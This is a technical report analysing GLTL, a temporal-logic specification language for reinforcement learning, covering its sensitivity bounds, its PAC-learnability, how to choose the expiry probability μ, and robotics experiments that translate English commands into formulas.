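With μ = 0.01, confusing a perfect action with one that leaks once in a billion steps costs about one ten-millionth (own calculation).

Littman and colleagues give a slightly different value, μ/(μ + ε) in the present notation. (They first use pᵢ for the chance of staying in g, but in this formula it is the chance of leaving.) Their expression holds if expiry and a leak can never fall on the same step, so that the run continues with probability 1 − μ − ε. Under their table for "always", however, an operator that expires just before a leak has already succeeded, so the true value is a little higher. At μ = 0.01 the gap is at most about 0.0025 (own calculation).

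The paper's statement about sensitivity is further off. The value falls most steeply at ε = 0, where the slope has magnitude (1 − μ)/μ, or 9 at μ = 0.1 and 99 at μ = 0.01 (own calculations). The paper states a maximum of 1/μ², or 100 and 10,000 for the same values of μ. This probably comes from a slip in the preceding line, which substitutes the example parameter but omits the 0.1 from the numerator, giving 1/(0.1 + ε). That expression equals 10 when ε is 0, so it can't be a probability. The stated bound is still true, but it makes GLTL look much more fragile than it is.

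The two-action example also turns out to be the worst case. Lobel and Parr derived the largest difference in value that a given error can cause, and proved that nobody can improve on their bound by exhibiting a pair of MDPs that reaches it. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever. In the other, it leaks into a worthless state with probability ε per step. With γ = 1 − μ, and with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their bound becomes

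1 − μ / (μ + (1 − μ)ε),

which is exactly the loss in the "always g" example. A GLTL formula with one operator over atomic propositions is never more sensitive than this in any environment (own derivation).

On the same scale, the original lemma gives (1 − μ)ε/μ, the tangent to this curve at ε = 0. The two bounds nearly agree for small errors. At μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the original lemma allows a difference of 0.099 and the tight bound 0.090. At ε = 0.05, the original lemma allows 4.95, which is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1, while the tight bound allows 0.83 (own calculations). The usual proof is loose because it counts another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two MDPs still have in common, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. *Theoretical Foundations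 and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes their result as a sign that further gains must come from better learning objectives, since the lemma can't be tightened further.

### Which LTL formulas an agent can learn

Yang and colleagues went beyond a single bad example and settled whether each LTL formula is learnable. They call a formula PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, in every environment, finds a policy within η of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on η, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

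They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of readings is always enough to tell whether it is true. "p holds now and at the next reading" is finitary. So is "p holds for 100 readings", although writing it in LTL takes a conjunction of 100 terms. None of the five task patterns in the 2017 paper is finitary, so none is PAC-learnable under LTL's own semantics.

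The proof uses two environments that look alike until a rare transition occurs. Both have a starting state g, a good state h and a bad state q, and the agent can never leave h or q. In the first environment, action 1 moves the agent from g to h with probability p, action 2 moves it from g to q with probability p, and otherwise it stays at g. In the second environment, the two actions swap roles. The task is "eventually h".

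1. In each environment, the right action reaches h with probability 1.
2. For any policy, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because whichever action finally takes the agent out of g is right in one environment and wrong in the other. No policy can therefore be within η of the best in both, if η is below one half.
3. A sample in which the agent never leaves g is equally likely in both environments. After such a sample, the learner's chance of picking a good policy is at most one half in at least one of them.
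4. With N samples, the chance of never leaving g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of failure is thus at least half of that, and it must not exceed δ.

Rearranging gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million (own calculations). Since p can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of samples is enough for every environment. The result holds even if the learner can sample any state and action directly, without having to reach that state.

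Yang and colleagues extend this to other formulas by looking for a sequence of labels that satisfies the formula if it repeats forever, but where a different ending could still violate the formula after any number of repetitions. (For some formulas, satisfying and violating are reversed.) For "always g", the sequence is g, g, g and so on. Every formula that isn't finitary has such a sequence, and labelling a longer version of the two environments with it reproduces the same problem.

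They also ran 15 existing algorithms for LTL objectives, each combining one of five ways of turning formulas into rewards with one of three standard learning methods. One test was the pair just described, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The other was a grid with cells in which the agent may get stuck. For every setting, they repeated the training until they could estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. More samples always helped, but the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell, as the theorem predicts. Users don't know p, so they can't tell when to stop. None of the 15 algorithms used GLTL, whose learnability the paper left open.

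### The proof for GLTL

The same three authors answered it in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They treat an objective as a function that scores every infinite sequence. The function is uniformly continuous if, for every permitted error η, there is a number H such that any two sequences with the same first H readings have scores within η of each other. LTL's "always g" is not uniformly continuous because, however large H is, a run that stays in g forever scores 1 and a run that first leaves g at reading H + 1 scores 0.

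A uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable because the learner can ignore everything after step H. The proof treats each possible history of up to H steps as a separate state, gives a single reward at the end based on that history's score, and applies an existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks. If a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy, then the objective is uniformly continuous and H is also computable. The program must return its estimate after reading finitely many labels, so later labels can't change the score much.

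(The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper constructs a discontinuous objective that is trivially learnable, because it penalises only one sequence, which no finite environment produces with positive probability.)

What remains is to show that GLTL scores qualify. An appendix does this for the shared-coin definition described earlier.

First, suppose that all the coins in a formula come up at the same reading H. Then the first H readings decide whether the formula is true. The proof works from the inside of the formula outwards. "Not", "and" and "or" add no dependence on readings after H. An outer "eventually", "always" or "until" doesn't add any either, because its own coin comes up at H and, by assumption, the formulas inside it don't depend on later readings.

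Second, if the operators have expiry probabilities μ₁, …, μₖ, all the coins come up together at a given reading with probability μ₁ × … × μₖ. The chance that this has not happened within H readings is

(1 − μ₁ × … × μₖ)ᴴ,

and two sequences that agree for H readings can't differ in score by more than this. Setting it equal to η and solving for H gives a sufficient horizon.

Third, a program can compute the score. It lists every possible pattern of coin flips over H readings, uses an ordinary LTL checker to see which patterns make the formula true, and adds up their probabilities. This would be too slow to use in practice, but the theorem requires only that the program finish.

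The proof has a small gap because the paper's grammar includes "next" but the induction has no case for it. The first step is false for formulas such as "eventually next p", where the label one reading after the shared expiry can still matter. The result can still be proved using a run of d + 1 consecutive readings on which all the coins come up, where d is the nesting depth of "next" operators (own derivation). The version of GLTL published in 2017 has no "next", so the gap doesn't affect it.

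For a formula with a single operator, the horizon is

H = log η / log(1 − μ).

With μ = 0.01 and a permitted error of 0.01, 459 readings are enough, which is about four and a half times the mean horizon (own calculation). Later events can change the score by at most one percentage point.

This explains how GLTL avoids the problem posed by the pair of environments above. With μ = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, even the right action satisfies "eventually h" with a probability of only about 0.0001, because the operator almost always expires first (own calculation). An agent that never sees an exit from g can't tell which action is right, but it loses almost nothing by guessing wrong. GLTL makes the task learnable by giving rare events almost no weight, which is acceptable if the designer also considers them unimportant.

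The proof's horizon grows very quickly with the number of operators, because the proof requires all their coins to come up at the same reading. For "always eventually g" with both expiry probabilities at 0.01, the horizon is about 46,000 readings. A more careful argument requires only that the outer coin come up and then the inner one, at the same reading or later, which reduces the horizon to about 660. The compiled machine for the same formula needs just 459, since every reading ends the run with probability at least 0.01 (own calculations). The horizon that Alur and colleagues use for discounted LTL also doesn't grow with the number of operators, because it depends only on the largest discount factor.

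### What the theorem leaves open

The 2023 definition of learnability requires only a finite bound on the number of samples, however large. It explicitly drops the earlier LTL paper's requirement that the bound grow polynomially. The proof's construction shows why, since it treats each history as a separate state. A 25-cell grid with four actions has 100 state-action pairs, so there are up to 10⁹¹⁸ histories of 459 steps (own calculation).

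The prospects for learning are much better when the formula is compiled into a finite automaton. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a learning algorithm with a polynomial guarantee keeps that guarantee when the environment is combined with a finite task automaton, because the result is just a larger finite MDP. The paper's automata are deterministic, but the reasoning should also apply to GLTL's automata, whose transition probabilities the learner knows in advance. For the red-green task on 25 cells, the combined MDP has at most 75 running states.

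The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about the LTL formula the designer may have started from. With μ = 0.01, an agent that chooses an action that leaks about once in 900 steps is within 0.1 of the best GLTL satisfaction probability, but its probability of satisfying the LTL formula □g is zero.

Making μ smaller works in any given environment for a formula with one operator, but how small it has to be depends on the environment. For a perfect action to beat a leaky one by at least 0.1, μ must be no more than about nine times the leak probability (own calculation), which the agent doesn't know. Yang and colleagues note the same obstacle for other relaxed versions of LTL. Some have a setting at which the learned policy is optimal for the original formula, but finding it requires knowing the transition probabilities. A rule that could pick a suitable μ for every environment in advance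 would make "always g" PAC-learnable, which their theorem rules out.

Some designers do have such knowledge. If an engineer can guarantee that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then 299 trials without a leak show with 95% confidence that an action never leaks (own calculation). In that case the agent can learn the LTL formula directly, and learnability is no reason to switch to GLTL.

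### The cost of a small μ

Longer horizons require more data, as the table shows for the "always g" example. The third column gives the largest leak probability that keeps an action within 0.1 of a perfect one. The fourth gives the number of leak-free trials an agent needs to be 95% confident that an action is at least that good (own calculations).

| μ | Steepest slope | Tolerable leak | Trials without a leak | Readings until later events matter by at most 0.01 |
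|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2% | about 240 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.11% | about 2,700 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.011% | about 27,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 0.0011% | about 270,000 | 46,050 |

When μ is cut tenfold, the agent needs ten times as many trials, or roughly 27 for each step of the mean horizon. This scaling is the best one could hope for, since a thousand steps of experience can't establish what will happen over a million. Kearns and Singh observe that in discounted problems generally, an agent needs at least as many actions as the horizon time to approach the best return, and they give algorithms for which the number of actions is polynomial in that time.

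The polynomial can grow steeply, though. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues rely on a bound for fixed-length tasks in which the number of samples grows with the third or fourth power of the horizon, depending on which term dominates. If the same bound applied to a GLTL task cut off at reading H, reducing μ from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the guaranteed number of samples by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000, rather than the factor of ten that linear growth would give (own calculation). Such bounds describe the worst case, and real tasks are probably easier. But a designer who picks a tiny μ just to be safe may get a specification that is learnable in theory but needs far too many samples to learn in practice.

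## Is the specification independent of the environment?

A designer who has chosen a formula and a value of μ will want to use both in more than one environment. Littman and colleagues promise this in the title of their 2017 paper and support it with a small worked example.

### The slip example

An agent starts in s₀ and has two actions. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state, b₁, for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ takes it to a harmless state and then to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p, a₂ instead takes it to another bad state, b₂, where it stays forever. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. Action a₁ always enters one, so a₂ is right for every p below 1.

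The paper first tries to get this behaviour from rewards, with +1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. Any penalty above 0.16 makes a₂ the better action when p = 0.1, but no penalty does so when p = 0.3.

The general condition explains the difference. Counting from the first move, a₁ is worth −r + γ. An agent stuck in b₂ pays r(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r/(1 − γ), so a₂ is worth (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ). The right action therefore wins when

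r × (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ.

If p is below 1 − γ, this gives r > pγ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p), which is 0.16 for the paper's numbers. If p is 1 − γ or more, no positive r works, because 1 − γ − p is zero or negative (own derivation). At p = 0.3, the only solutions are r < −0.48. Littman and colleagues mention these in a footnote and dismiss them because a negative penalty rewards the agent for bumping into things.

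With rewards, the agent is penalized for its discounted number of visits to bad states. Action a₁ leads to exactly one, while a₂ leads to p/(1 − γ) on average, which is more than one when the slip probability p exceeds 1 − γ. A larger penalty then only makes a₂ look worse. Raising γ doesn't help either, because it lowers this threshold, and at γ = 0.99 any slip probability above 1% makes a₂ the worse choice.

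The GLTL version of the task is ¬bad U_μ goal. Action a₁ fails at b₁ and scores 0. Action a₂ reaches the goal at reading 3 unless the agent slips, so it scores (1 − p)(1 − μ)², which is positive for every p below 1. The best policy takes a₂ whatever the slip probability, and the designer has no penalty to tune. (At this point the 2017 paper prints a₁ as the chosen action "regardless of the value of p". That contradicts its own analysis of the example and is presumably a slip of the subscript.)

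Littman and colleagues call the example perhaps a bit contrived, but report seeing the same effect in large and natural state spaces. The claim that no reward function works assumes the same penalty for both bad states. A penalty of 0.8 on b₁ and none on b₂ gives the right behaviour for every p below 1 (own calculation), but the designer has to know which bad state is the trap to write that reward.

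### Memory and termination

The earlier objection was that a plain reward of +1 at the goal also works if the run ends at the first bad state.

The paper instead credits a bit of memory that limits the penalty to the first encounter with a bad state, but this isn't quite sufficient. If the goal still gives its reward after a bad state, a₁ remains worth −r + γ and a₂ is worth (1 − p)γ − pr, so a₂ is better only if r exceeds pγ/(1 − p). The designer again has to choose a penalty that depends on p. The table gives the penalties that make a₂ the better action at γ = 0.8. The results for penalties on every visit at p = 0.1 and 0.3 come from the paper, and the rest were calculated for this report.

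| Slip probability | Penalty on every visit | Penalty on the first visit only | Run ends at the first bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.16 | above 0.09 | any, including 0 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.19 | any, including 0 |
| 0.3 | none works | above 0.34 | any, including 0 |
| 0.9 | none works | above 7.2 | any, including 0 |

The compiled machine moves to its reject state once an agent touches a bad state, so the agent gets nothing for reaching the goal afterward.

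The objection is correct for this task, and an experienced designer would probably have ended the episode anyway. In GLTL's defense, the compiler supplies the memory and the termination automatically, which is more useful when the right stopping rule is less obvious. In the red-green task, touching blue has to end the run if the agent hasn't reached red yet, but not afterwards. A designer can work that out by hand, but could make a mistake on each new task.

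Four years later, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Littman co-wrote, generalized the complaint about rewards. In its scenario, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through rewards. She can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. For each type of definition, there is at least one environment with a task that no reward function can express. Suppose that Bob has two actions in each of two states, and Alice accepts every policy except the one that uses the second action in both. In one such environment, any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the fourth just as good. The paper also proves that a single reward function may fail to express a task across several environments, so Alice has to know which one Bob will be in.

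The rewards in these results can depend on the current state and action but not on history. The results therefore support adding memory to rewards, as GLTL does, but they give no reason to choose GLTL over a reward machine.

### Writing the task without naming states

Calling a specification "environment-independent" can mean at least three things: that a designer can write it without naming the states of any particular environment, that an algorithm can compile it without knowing the transition probabilities, or that it leads to the intended behaviour in every environment. Users presumably hope for the third.

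GLTL formulas don't name states. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* makes this precise by defining an environment-generic objective, a function that scores infinite sequences of "features". Each environment has its own labelling function, which turns its states and actions into features. The objective "reach the goal" can then apply to grids of any size, with any set of actions. For GLTL, the features are the sets of atomic propositions that hold.

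This criterion is weak, because ordinary discounted reward also meets it. There, the features are numbers, the objective is their discounted sum, and the labelling function is the reward function. Even the reward that failed in the slip example can be written without naming states, as "+1 for *goal*, −r for *bad*".

A designer can check whether b₂ is a bad state by inspecting the state, because the label doesn't depend on p. Whether r = 0.16 is a suitable penalty depends on p, on γ and on how long the agent stays in b₂. If the transition probabilities change, a tuned penalty often stops being suitable, but the label is still correct. This seems to me the best argument in the 2017 paper's favour.

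### Compiling without the transition probabilities

A learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, so a translation from a formula to rewards can't depend on them. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies which translations meet this requirement. Under its definition, a translation may add states and coin flips, as long as a learner can simulate the new problem by acting in the original environment. The joint MDP fits this definition, and maximising its reward gives the best GLTL policy whatever the transition probabilities are.

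The answer is different if the designer started from an LTL formula. Alur and colleagues prove that even for "eventually b", no discounted reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They fix a set of states, actions and labels, and show that for any discount factor and reward machine, some transition probabilities make the best policy for the reward suboptimal for the formula. In their proof, one action can reach b at once but sometimes ends in a dead state. The other leads to a waiting state that the agent is sure to leave for b sooner or later. If the wait is long enough, the risky action has the higher expected discounted reward. The proof doesn't need the reward machine to be finite, so giving the reward more memory wouldn't help.

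Long-run average rewards avoid the problem for simple formulas. If a machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent reaches b, the expected average reward equals the probability of reaching b, however long the agent takes. For "always eventually b", Alur and colleagues show that no single machine that reads only labels works in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for a particular environment's states and actions could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that such a machine exists for every LTL formula and can be built without knowing the transition probabilities. An agent can then learn the optimal policy in the limit, but there is no bound on how long this takes.

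The relaxed versions of LTL mentioned earlier are not independent of the environment, because the right parameter values depend on the transition probabilities. In one version that Alur and colleagues describe, the run moves to a final state with probability 1 − λ after each visit to an accepting state of the formula's automaton, and the agent maximises its chance of reaching that final state. In practice, people pick a default λ close to 1 and hope it is close enough.

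### Two routes to the goal

The slip example doesn't test the choice of μ, because the wrong action cannot succeed at any μ. A fairer test needs two actions that can both succeed.

Suppose a robot must cross a room to its charger without breaking a vase. The short route reaches the charger at reading 5 but passes close to the vase, which the robot knocks over in 10% of runs. The long route reaches the charger at reading 20 and never endangers the vase. The task is ¬broken U_μ charger, and the scores are as follows (own calculations).

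| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| μ = 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| μ = 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| μ = 0.005, with 50 and 200 readings | 0.70 | 0.37 |

At μ = 0.01 the best policy risks the vase, and at μ = 0.005 it doesn't. In the last row, an engineer has made the time steps ten times shorter, so the routes take 50 and 200 readings. The room, the vase and the formula are unchanged, but the robot goes back to the risky route. Moving it to a room ten times as large would have the same effect. In the program analogy, the specification is like a sorting routine that works only on lists below a certain length.

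The threshold is easy to derive. Let the safe route take d more readings than the risky one, and let ρ be the risk that it avoids. The safe route wins when (1 − μ)ᵈ > 1 − ρ, or

μ < 1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/d),

which is roughly ρ/d when ρ is small. For the vase, d is 15 and the threshold is about 0.0070. With the finer steps, d is 150 and the threshold falls to about 0.00070. Since ρ can be as small as we like and d as large, every fixed μ is above the threshold in some environment (own derivation).

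Alur and colleagues might not call the risky choice a mistake. Their later paper on discounted LTL treats the preference for earlier success as desirable because it makes agents prompt. On that view, a GLTL formula does keep the trade-off between time and risk constant across environments. At μ = 0.01, avoiding 15 extra readings is worth a risk of up to 14% in any room (own calculation). But a reward of −0.04 per move also sets a constant trade-off, and the 2017 paper objected that such rewards need adjusting from one environment to the next.

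The problem is partly due to the shape of the geometric distribution. A designer who chose μ = 0.01 to mean "within about 100 readings" would be surprised to see the robot take the risky short route, since the long one takes only 20. With the chain of ten stages described earlier, which has the same mean horizon, the short route scores 0.90 and the long one 1.00. But the chain doesn't solve the problem of finer steps. When the routes take 50 and 200 readings, the short one scores 0.88 and the long one less than 0.01 (own calculations).

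### Choosing μ

Stating the horizon in seconds and calculating μ from it removes the dependence on step length. If each new step is h times as long as the old one, the new expiry probability should be 1 − (1 − μ)ʰ. With steps a tenth as long, μ falls from 0.005 to about 0.0005, and the two routes again score 0.88 and 0.91 (own calculations). *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies the same correction to discount factors, raising γ to the power of the step length "to prevent unfair shortsightedness". *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that tuning γ for one step length can produce an unintuitive dependence on that choice.

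Physical units don't help with the larger room, where the detour takes longer. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) traces this to exponential discounting itself, which fixes a characteristic time scale. Its examples are a coffee that arrives about a minute after payment and a train that takes about 20 minutes. The paper instead proposes power-law discounting, which has no built-in scale. If the weight of a success at reading t were 1/t, the short route would score 3.6 times as high as the long one at both step lengths (own calculation). The ranking would be stable, but the robot would always endanger the vase. It would also have to count steps, because only geometric horizons are memoryless.

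A more practical approach is to choose μ from a trade-off the designer can judge. Suppose a one-minute delay is acceptable if it avoids a 1% risk of failure, and the robot takes ten readings per second. Then d is 600, and μ should be at most about 0.000017, which gives a mean horizon of roughly 100 minutes (own calculations). If two operators run at once and the task fails when either expires, the μ for each should be about half that value. There is no reason to make μ much smaller, since that slows learning.

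Designers who know roughly how long a task should take can stay close to LTL across a whole class of environments. Suppose that some policy with the highest LTL satisfaction probability takes m steps on average in the runs where it succeeds. For "eventually" or "until" over atomic propositions, the best GLTL policy then has at least (1 − μ)ᵐ times that highest probability, because the average of (1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹ is never less than (1 − μ) raised to the average of T − 1. For tasks that take up to 1,000 steps on average, μ = 0.00005 keeps the loss below 5% (own derivation). The designer needs only an upper limit on m, which somebody can roughly estimate in many applications, and doesn't need the transition probabilities.

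When the environment is fully known, a small enough μ gives policies that are also optimal for LTL. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that every finite MDP has a threshold discount factor above which any optimal policy remains optimal for all discount factors closer to 1. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either identical or cross only finitely many times. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a last crossing before 1. For the vase, it is at γ ≈ 0.993, which matches the earlier threshold of μ ≈ 0.0070. As μ approaches 0, the score of an "until" over atomic propositions approaches its LTL satisfaction probability, so policies that are optimal for μ below the threshold are also optimal for LTL (own derivation).

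The threshold can be extremely close to 1, though. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) bound the threshold using the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They cite constructions with n states in which 1/(1 − γ), the mean horizon in GLTL's terms, must be on the order of 2 to the power n/3. For example, the safe route might be a corridor of 20 cells in which every step has a 50% chance of sending the robot back to the start. Getting through takes about 2.1 million steps on average, and the robot prefers the corridor to a 10% risk only if μ is below about one in 19 million (own calculations).

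If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can shrink μ as learning proceeds. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* does something similar with the smallest transition probability. Its algorithm starts with a guess of 1/2 and halves it at each stage, tightening its accuracy and confidence targets at the same rate. Once the guess is low enough, each stage's guarantee is valid, and the policy is eventually optimal. Halving μ in the same way would make the robot spare the vase from the eighth stage onwards, or from the eleventh with the finer steps (own calculation). But the designer cannot tell when μ is small enough, so there is no safe point at which to stop.

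Another method, from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023), discounts only successive visits to accepting states, which the agent must keep visiting to satisfy the formula, and ignores the time between them. *DeepLTL* (2024) illustrates the need for this with a choice between a safe cycle, which reaches an accepting state every second step, and a quicker one that carries a 1% risk of a dead end. Ordinary discounting favours the risky cycle, even for γ close to 1, because that cycle collects rewards about twice as fast. Eventual discounting favours the safe one. For the vase, this method would rank the routes as LTL does. But it would also bring back LTL's sensitivity to very rare events, which causes the learning problem that random horizons were meant to solve.

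### The labelling function

Yang and colleagues define an LTL specification as a labelling function paired with a formula, and the same definition applies to GLTL. Only the formula stays the same from one environment to the next.

Labeling errors can make the robot prefer the wrong route even when μ was chosen carefully. Suppose the robot's camera detects only half of the broken vases. The short route then appears to carry a 5% risk, and at μ = 0.005 it scores 0.93 against 0.91 for the long route. The designer would need a μ below about 0.0034 for the long route to score higher. If the camera never detects a broken vase, no value of μ makes the long route score higher, because the short route appears quicker and free of risk (own calculations).

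Even accurate labels leave a choice about what the propositions refer to. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, compare three options for a robot with imperfect sensors. A proposition can refer to the robot's true state, to its actions and sensor readings, or to its belief, meaning the set of states consistent with everything it has done and sensed so far. A formula about true states can look exactly like one about beliefs, and yet the two may describe different tasks. Some tasks have a formula under one option and none under another:

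| Task | True states | Actions and readings | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the leftmost cell of a corridor, with no sensor and an unknown starting cell | yes | no | no |
| Get at least one distance reading with the wrong sign | no | yes | no |
| Get a light reading that settles which side of the room the robot is on | no | yes | yes |
| Keep returning to a goal that the robot can detect | yes | yes | yes |

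In the corridor task, a robot that starts in the leftmost cell succeeds immediately, while one that starts in the next cell and only ever moves right never succeeds. Both have the same history of actions, so no formula about that history can distinguish them. In the second task, the sensor reports the distance to the left-hand wall but gets the sign wrong at random. Two runs can pass through the same cells and differ in whether the sign was wrong, so a formula about cells can't express whether this error occurred.

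These results are about LTL, but they should also apply to GLTL, which uses the same labels. They matter most when a designer moves a task from a simulator to a real robot. In the simulator, "at the charger" can refer to the robot's true position, which the program has access to. On the real robot, it has to be computed from sensor readings. The formula is the same in both, but on the robot it is satisfied when the sensor readings indicate a charger, whether or not one is there.

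## Does the formula say what the designer meant?

A designer can get the labels and μ right and still write a formula for the wrong task. The main practical test of GLTL, a robotics project at Brown University, ran into this problem. Studies of people who read and write ordinary LTL suggest such mistakes are common.

### Translating English commands into GLTL

Most robot owners will never write a temporal formula, so Gopalan and colleagues trained neural networks to translate English commands into GLTL formulas. Their system then compiles the formula into a specification MDP and passes the joint MDP to a standard planner. They chose GLTL over other versions of LTL because it works with such planners.

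The commands came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw how a robot should behave and were asked for one sentence that would make it do so. In the first domain, a robot moves between coloured rooms, and the workers saw pictures with green arrows for good routes and red arrows for bad ones. In the second, they watched short videos of a robot moving blocks from a table to a bin.

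The workers preferred to say what the robot should do rather than what it should avoid. When shown pictures meant to elicit "go to the green room and avoid the yellow room", they often listed rooms to pass through instead. That is a different task, so the researchers went through the data by hand and gave such commands a formula that matched the words.

This left 501 commands for the rooms, with 15 distinct formulas, and 345 for the blocks, with 2. The researchers added 356 commands from an earlier dataset to the rooms set. They then created more commands by swapping colour words, which raised the number of formulas to 39 for the rooms and 5 for the blocks.

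| | Commands | Formulas translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, original data | 857 | 93.1–93.5% |
| Rooms, expanded data | 3,382 | 95.0–95.5% |
| Blocks, original data | 345 | 86.1–87.2% |
| Blocks, expanded data | 745 | 93.4–93.9% |

The ranges cover three network designs, which performed about equally well. A translation counted as correct only if the whole formula matched. The original block data had only two formulas to choose from, so the result there is less impressive than it looks.

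The networks did much worse when the researchers trained them on some of the 39 room formulas and tested them on the rest. The researchers concluded that this kind of generalisation was "still an open challenge". In his thesis, *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans* (2019), Gopalan added word representations trained on other text. They helped with unseen formulas when training data was scarce, but not with familiar ones.

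Some errors were harmless, such as long commands that came out as invalid formulas. In others, the network swapped the two rooms, so the formula required the robot to go to the room it was supposed to avoid. A planner will carry out such a formula without detecting the error.

These networks were small, and a current language model would almost certainly translate such short commands better. But a better translation still wouldn't specify the horizon. Nobody who says "go to the green room" mentions an expiry probability, and the published formulas have no μ on their operators, so the experimenters had to choose that probability for the speaker.

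### "Not always red"

A translation score also depends on the formulas that the researchers treat as correct. Among their examples, Gopalan and colleagues pair the command "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" with

◇blue ∧ ¬□red,

or "eventually blue, and not always red". This doesn't forbid the red room. "Not always red" is true as soon as the robot is anywhere else, and a robot that reaches the blue room has necessarily left the red one. The second half of the formula therefore adds nothing, and the whole means "go to the blue room".

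There are two natural corrections. The formula ¬red U blue requires the robot to stay out of the red room until it reaches the blue one, while ◇blue ∧ □¬red requires it to stay out of the red one for good. The table shows the scores for three runs by a robot that starts outside both rooms, with every μ set to 0.01 (own calculations).

| Run | ◇blue ∧ ¬□red (as printed) | ¬red U blue | ◇blue ∧ □¬red |
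|---|---|---|---|
| Enters red at reading 3, reaches blue at reading 5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Goes around red, reaches blue at reading 9 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Same, but enters red at reading 50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Under the printed formula, the best policy is to walk straight through the red room. The workers were describing routes, so they probably meant "until". A later paper from the same group, *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019), uses "until" to express avoidance.

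The mistake may be only in the notation. Gopalan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a wheeled robot whose tasks included avoiding rooms, and they report that it responded accurately. If the planner had used the printed formula, the robot would have taken any shortcut through a forbidden room. Perhaps they used ¬□ as shorthand for "never", or put two symbols in the wrong order. But the same formula appears in a second example with other colours, and again in Gopalan's thesis a year later. A network that exactly reproduces a wrong formula is scored as correct, so the mistake could not have shown up in the accuracy figures.

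### The robot that began to bin red blocks

The block experiment produced the clearest failure. The robot could either scan the table, which might reveal a newly placed block, or move a block to the bin. One of its two tasks was to bin every block except the red ones. In simulation, with a discount factor of 0.99, it left the red blocks alone at first but began to pick them up after about 5 to 10 blocks appeared. It still binned more non-red blocks than red ones, even when most blocks were red.

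Gopalan and colleagues attribute this to the random horizon, since the longer the robot works, the more likely the formula no longer constrains it. They suggest raising the discount factor, though this slows planning.

The explanation requires the simulation to have flipped the coins while the robot was acting, which the paper doesn't specify. If it did, with μ = 0.01 for every operator, and two operators are usually running, each step ends the run with a probability of about 0.02, and half of all runs end within 35 steps. If every scan reveals a block, ten blocks take at most 20 steps, and only about a third of runs have ended by then (own calculations). The timing fits if many scans found nothing. The robot's later behaviour fits less well, because after expiry the robot has no reason to keep preferring non-red blocks.

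If the simulation did not flip coins during execution, elapsed time can't be the cause, since the horizon is memoryless. The size of the problem did change. Ten blocks can be divided between table and bin in 1,024 ways, and a planner that no longer solves the problem exactly may choose badly.

The formula itself is another suspect. It is printed as

□((S U ¬NR) ∧ ◇NR),

where S means that the robot has scanned the table, and NR that all blocks "except the red ones" are in the bin. This could mean two things. If NR concerns only the non-red blocks, nothing in the formula forbids binning a red one, and no discount factor will help.

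If NR also requires the red blocks to stay out of the bin, a single red block in the bin makes NR false forever, because the robot can't take blocks out again. That violates the LTL formula, but the compiled machine still gives the robot a score of about 0.50 from then on, for the same reason that it gives about half to an agent that never visits its goal. Binning a red block also completes "scan until NR is false". Once the table holds only red blocks, this is the robot's best move if it expects a new non-red block in fewer than about 1% of its scans (own calculations). Binning a red block isn't what anyone meant by the command, but this incentive probably doesn't explain the experiment, where the robot behaved well at first.

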